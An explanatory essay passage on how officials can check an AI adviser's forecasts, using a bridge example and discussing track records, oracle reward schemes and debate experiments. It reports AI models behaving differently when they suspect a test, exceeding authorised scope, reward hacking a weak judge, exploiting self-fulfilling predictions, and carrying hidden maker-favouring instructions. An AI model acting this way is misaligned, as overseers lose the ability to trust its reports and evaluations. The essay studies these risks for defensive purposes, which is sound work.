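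On AI regulation, then, the official needs at least one opinion from a source that doesn't sell AI. Shulman suggests that independent watchdogs could test the main companies' models for honesty and bias. A watchdog could ask each model about many pairs of proposals that are identical except for which company would benefit, and see whether the model favours its own maker. This test wouldn't reveal a bias in favour of the whole industry, so the watchdog could also compare the models' advice on regulating AI with their advice on regulating other risky products, such as medicines.

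### Whether a good record carries over

A good record on short forecasts about cracks is weak evidence about how long a girder will last, and weaker evidence about a 30-year transport policy. Shulman therefore suggests testing methods of reasoning as well as individual answers. Researchers could look for rules that make an AI's answers more reliable on questions with known answers, then have it follow them on harder questions. One such rule for people is to register a hypothesis before collecting the data. Shulman says about half of the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, while findings from studies that a journal accepted before seeing the results hold up about as often as they should. Researchers could also train an AI to deceive while following the rules, and keep only the rules that stop it from succeeding.

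This is probably the best available approach, but it still relies on a method working where nobody has tested it. It makes sense to test the method on the hardest questions with known answers. Researchers could train a model only on documents from before a certain year, ask it what happened next, and compare its forecasts with history. The main difficulty, as Shulman points out, is that there is only one history. If a model learns from its mistakes about the 2008 recession, it also learns something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those are no longer a fair test.

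This makes a long record less impressive than it looks. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they give as much information about average accuracy as this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, 1,000 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. A system that made 1,000 good economic forecasts during one long boom may have done little more than predict that the boom would continue. The department's old bridges are a better test because one bridge's bearings seize up more or less independently of another's, though a change in the weather or road salting could affect them all.

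### When the system recognises a test

A record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The six models that OpenAI studied suspected they were being evaluated far more often in a test than in real coding sessions. Suppose a system reports missing evidence 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 70% of test cases and 15% of real ones, it will report missing evidence in about 90% of test cases and 82% of real ones.

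These reporting percentages are invented, and the effect could go the other way, as it did when OpenAI compared models' responses to warnings. A system's ability to recognize a test is also a bigger problem when the test measures honesty than when it measures ability. A system can decide to mention a missing file because someone may be watching, but suspecting a test doesn't help it predict how fast a girder will rust. The department can reduce the problem by removing dates and names from old bridge records and mixing those records in with the system's ordinary work.

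Tests still find faults. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model didn't hide this fault by recognising the tests, but if a later version passes, OpenAI will have to find out whether the fault is gone or the new version is just better at recognising tests.

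### Judgement inside the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, raised a more basic objection to AI advisers in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that an AI that only answers questions would still need goals, though people who propose one often say it wouldn't. It would need them to decide how to think, including what information to collect and which of all possible responses counts as an answer. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't feel as if they are pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, and had already bought a watch and learned to look at it.

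He was writing about an AI far more intelligent than people, and his main worry was that a powerful search for answers would have harmful side effects. Jaan Tallinn later made a similar argument to Holden Karnofsky. But the objection also applies to ordinary advice. When the official asks how many safe years the bridge has left, the system has to choose how much risk counts as safe and whether to mention that the estimate depends on traffic. An official who can't check the estimate may not notice that the system made these choices.

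Yudkowsky also asked whether the AI would consider what happens when people act on its answers, and whether it would care about the same consequences they do. If it didn't, it could give a correct answer without warning them of a serious danger, but if it did, its designers would already have solved the problem of giving an AI good values, which they had hoped to avoid by building something that only answers questions.

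Current systems weaken part of this argument. They have learned much ordinary judgement from human writing and from people's ratings, without anyone having to write it all down. When asked about a bridge, they usually mention safety unprompted. But nobody can inspect what a system has learned to confirm that its judgement will be sound on an unfamiliar question. Yudkowsky claimed that building a safe question-answering AI would involve most of the difficulties of building a safe AI of any kind, not that it was impossible.

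### Predictions that change the outcome

Even a forecast with a clear outcome can be hard to score if people act on it. If the system predicts that the bridge will last 6 years, the official may ban lorries, and the bridge may then last 10. The forecast will look wrong although it was right about what would have happened without the ban. Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

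Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with invented companies whose profits depend partly on what an AI predicts. If p is the profit that a company would make without a published prediction, and o is the prediction, its actual profit is

0.7p + 0.6o.

Suppose p is 6. If the AI publishes a prediction of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. A prediction of 10.5 would be right, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An AI rewarded for matching the published outcome would therefore learn to say 10.5. It would have a perfect record, but 4.5 of the profit would exist only because of its prediction. When several predictions would each come true if published, rewarding accuracy gives the AI no reason to choose the one that is best for people.

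Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the AI only for answers that nobody reads. Software hides a small, random share of the answers, waits to see what happens, and scores them. The AI's reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the software hid the answer and 0 if people read it, F is the actual outcome and S is a score for accuracy. One suitable score is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the AI gives its honest average expectation. The AI gains nothing from the effect of its answers on readers, because it earns nothing when anyone reads them. Its best strategy is to answer every question as if nobody will see the answer.

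They trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones, because it had learned to predict the profit each company would make if the prediction stayed hidden. Such predictions would be a poor guide for an investor but would better suit the bridge official, who wants to know how long the bridge will last if nobody acts on the system's warning.

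This method would be awkward to use on real bridges. If the department hid one answer in 20, it would need 2,000 bridges to get 100 scores, and it might hide a warning that a bridge was about to collapse. It would have to keep up its normal inspections and treat the bridges with hidden answers as it would have without the system. The question also has to be one that software can score later. An adviser wouldn't be rewarded for a hidden answer about a 30-year policy until 2056, so this method can improve the adviser's incentives but can't make a distant outcome easier to check.

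### Breaking an answer into steps

A weaker checker may be able to check a stronger adviser's answer one step at a time, because following an argument can be easier than coming up with it. Shulman makes this point about two countries, one with better AI than the other. The country with the weaker AI could use its own models to question the other country's model and check its evidence.

Suppose the system's estimate for the bridge is a simple division. The girder can safely lose another 3 millimetres of steel and is losing 0.5 millimetres a year, so it has 6 years left. The engineer agrees about the 3 millimetres but thinks the girder is losing only 0.25 a year, which gives 12 years. The official still can't do the engineering, but now knows that the two disagree only about how fast the girder is losing steel. Someone can check that by measuring the girder and comparing the result with its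 thickness at an earlier inspection.

Most analyses have many steps. If one step in a 40-step report is wrong, an official who has time to check five at random has only a 12.5% chance of finding the mistake. Checking the steps also won't reveal a missing one, such as a crack that nobody included in the calculation. And some steps are no easier to check than the final answer. A 30-year plan might depend on how many people will drive in 2050, which can be written as a separate step but can't be looked up.

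Setting out an AI's work in short steps doesn't help much on its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training experiments at Google DeepMind in which researchers asked a model to present its solutions to mathematics problems in short numbered steps for a weaker AI judge. The model's accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions, then fell quickly as training continued. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort the model would otherwise have put into the mathematics.

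### Debate between two systems

A knowledgeable opponent could save the official from checking all 40 steps by pointing out the wrong one. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI, chooses between them. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

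In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI judges. The debates covered little-known scientific and technical developments. One was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The judges chose between two answers, read three short arguments from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

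| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people who read a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| People who heard one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small model), after a debate | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people with one adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate helped people, but those judging alone were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their confidence was some guide to accuracy, since 74% of people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right. Group discussion afterwards made no difference to accuracy.

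In the comparison with a single adviser, Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others, so anyone who always believed it would have been right about half the time. The result suggests that a debate can protect people from an adviser that is often wrong, but it doesn't show that a debate is better than one adviser that is usually right.

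People can also be swayed by how a debater presents a case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, in which both debaters used the same facts. Changing the style of one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the change had swayed at least one AI judge, so style changes might have a smaller effect on average. But training a system to win debates would select for persuasive styles in much the same way.

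Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without a critic.

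However, without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. By the end of training, the critic rarely described a correct solution as correct, even when instructed to. The official should therefore expect a system rewarded for finding faults to find them even in a good report.

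Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with an answer if it thought the answer was right. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the weaker model's verdicts in three pairs. In those pairs, the weaker model accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after hearing only from the model that had answered. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

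In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a second opinion can't help much if it is no better than the judge's own, or if the judge just repeats it.

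Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the model reply to its critic helped, but only when they had deliberately weakened the judge. An official could therefore get much of the benefit of a debate with little effort by giving the system's report to a different AI system, asking for the most serious mistake that someone could check, and having the engineer check it.

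All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to measure whether debate helped. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) couldn't calculate the judges' accuracy because it examined debates on subjective questions. So debate's success on questions people can check, like a good track record, may not carry over to a 30-year policy. If the two sides disagree about how much money a life saved is worth, there may be no mistake for either to expose.

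### Comparing systems that different people built

Shulman's last safeguard is to have groups with opposing interests build their own systems. If left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each train a model to predict events accurately, and the models then agree about a disputed policy, voters on both sides have a reason to believe them. He compares this to the way scientists of many religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs, even though their religions have different creation stories.

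The comparison works only if the groups work independently. Scientists of different religions have examined different rocks with different methods. Rival AI companies, however, train on much of the same text, and their models often make the same mistakes. If two political parties each adapted the same company's model, agreement between the results would be even less reassuring.

Carro and colleagues found some evidence that discussion helps AI judges more when a group contains different models. They told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of different models. In groups made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though the drop could be due to chance. When a judge in the minority was right, it gave up the correct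 answer 11% of the time in the mixed groups and 17% of the time in the Claude-only groups. The judges in mixed groups also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come only from using different models.

Comparison is hardest when one side is far ahead. Shulman says that a country with weaker AI can't fully check a stronger country's system, and the stronger country may refuse to hand over a copy because the system is part of its bargaining power. Even with a copy, inspectors couldn't currently be sure of finding a hidden instruction that makes the system favour its maker in certain situations.

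A small town with one old footbridge has a milder version of this problem. It can't build its own AI system or run a debate experiment, and it may never have enough bridges to test anyone's forecasts. An engineers' association could test several systems on the same old bridges each year on behalf of many towns and publish the systems' mistakes.
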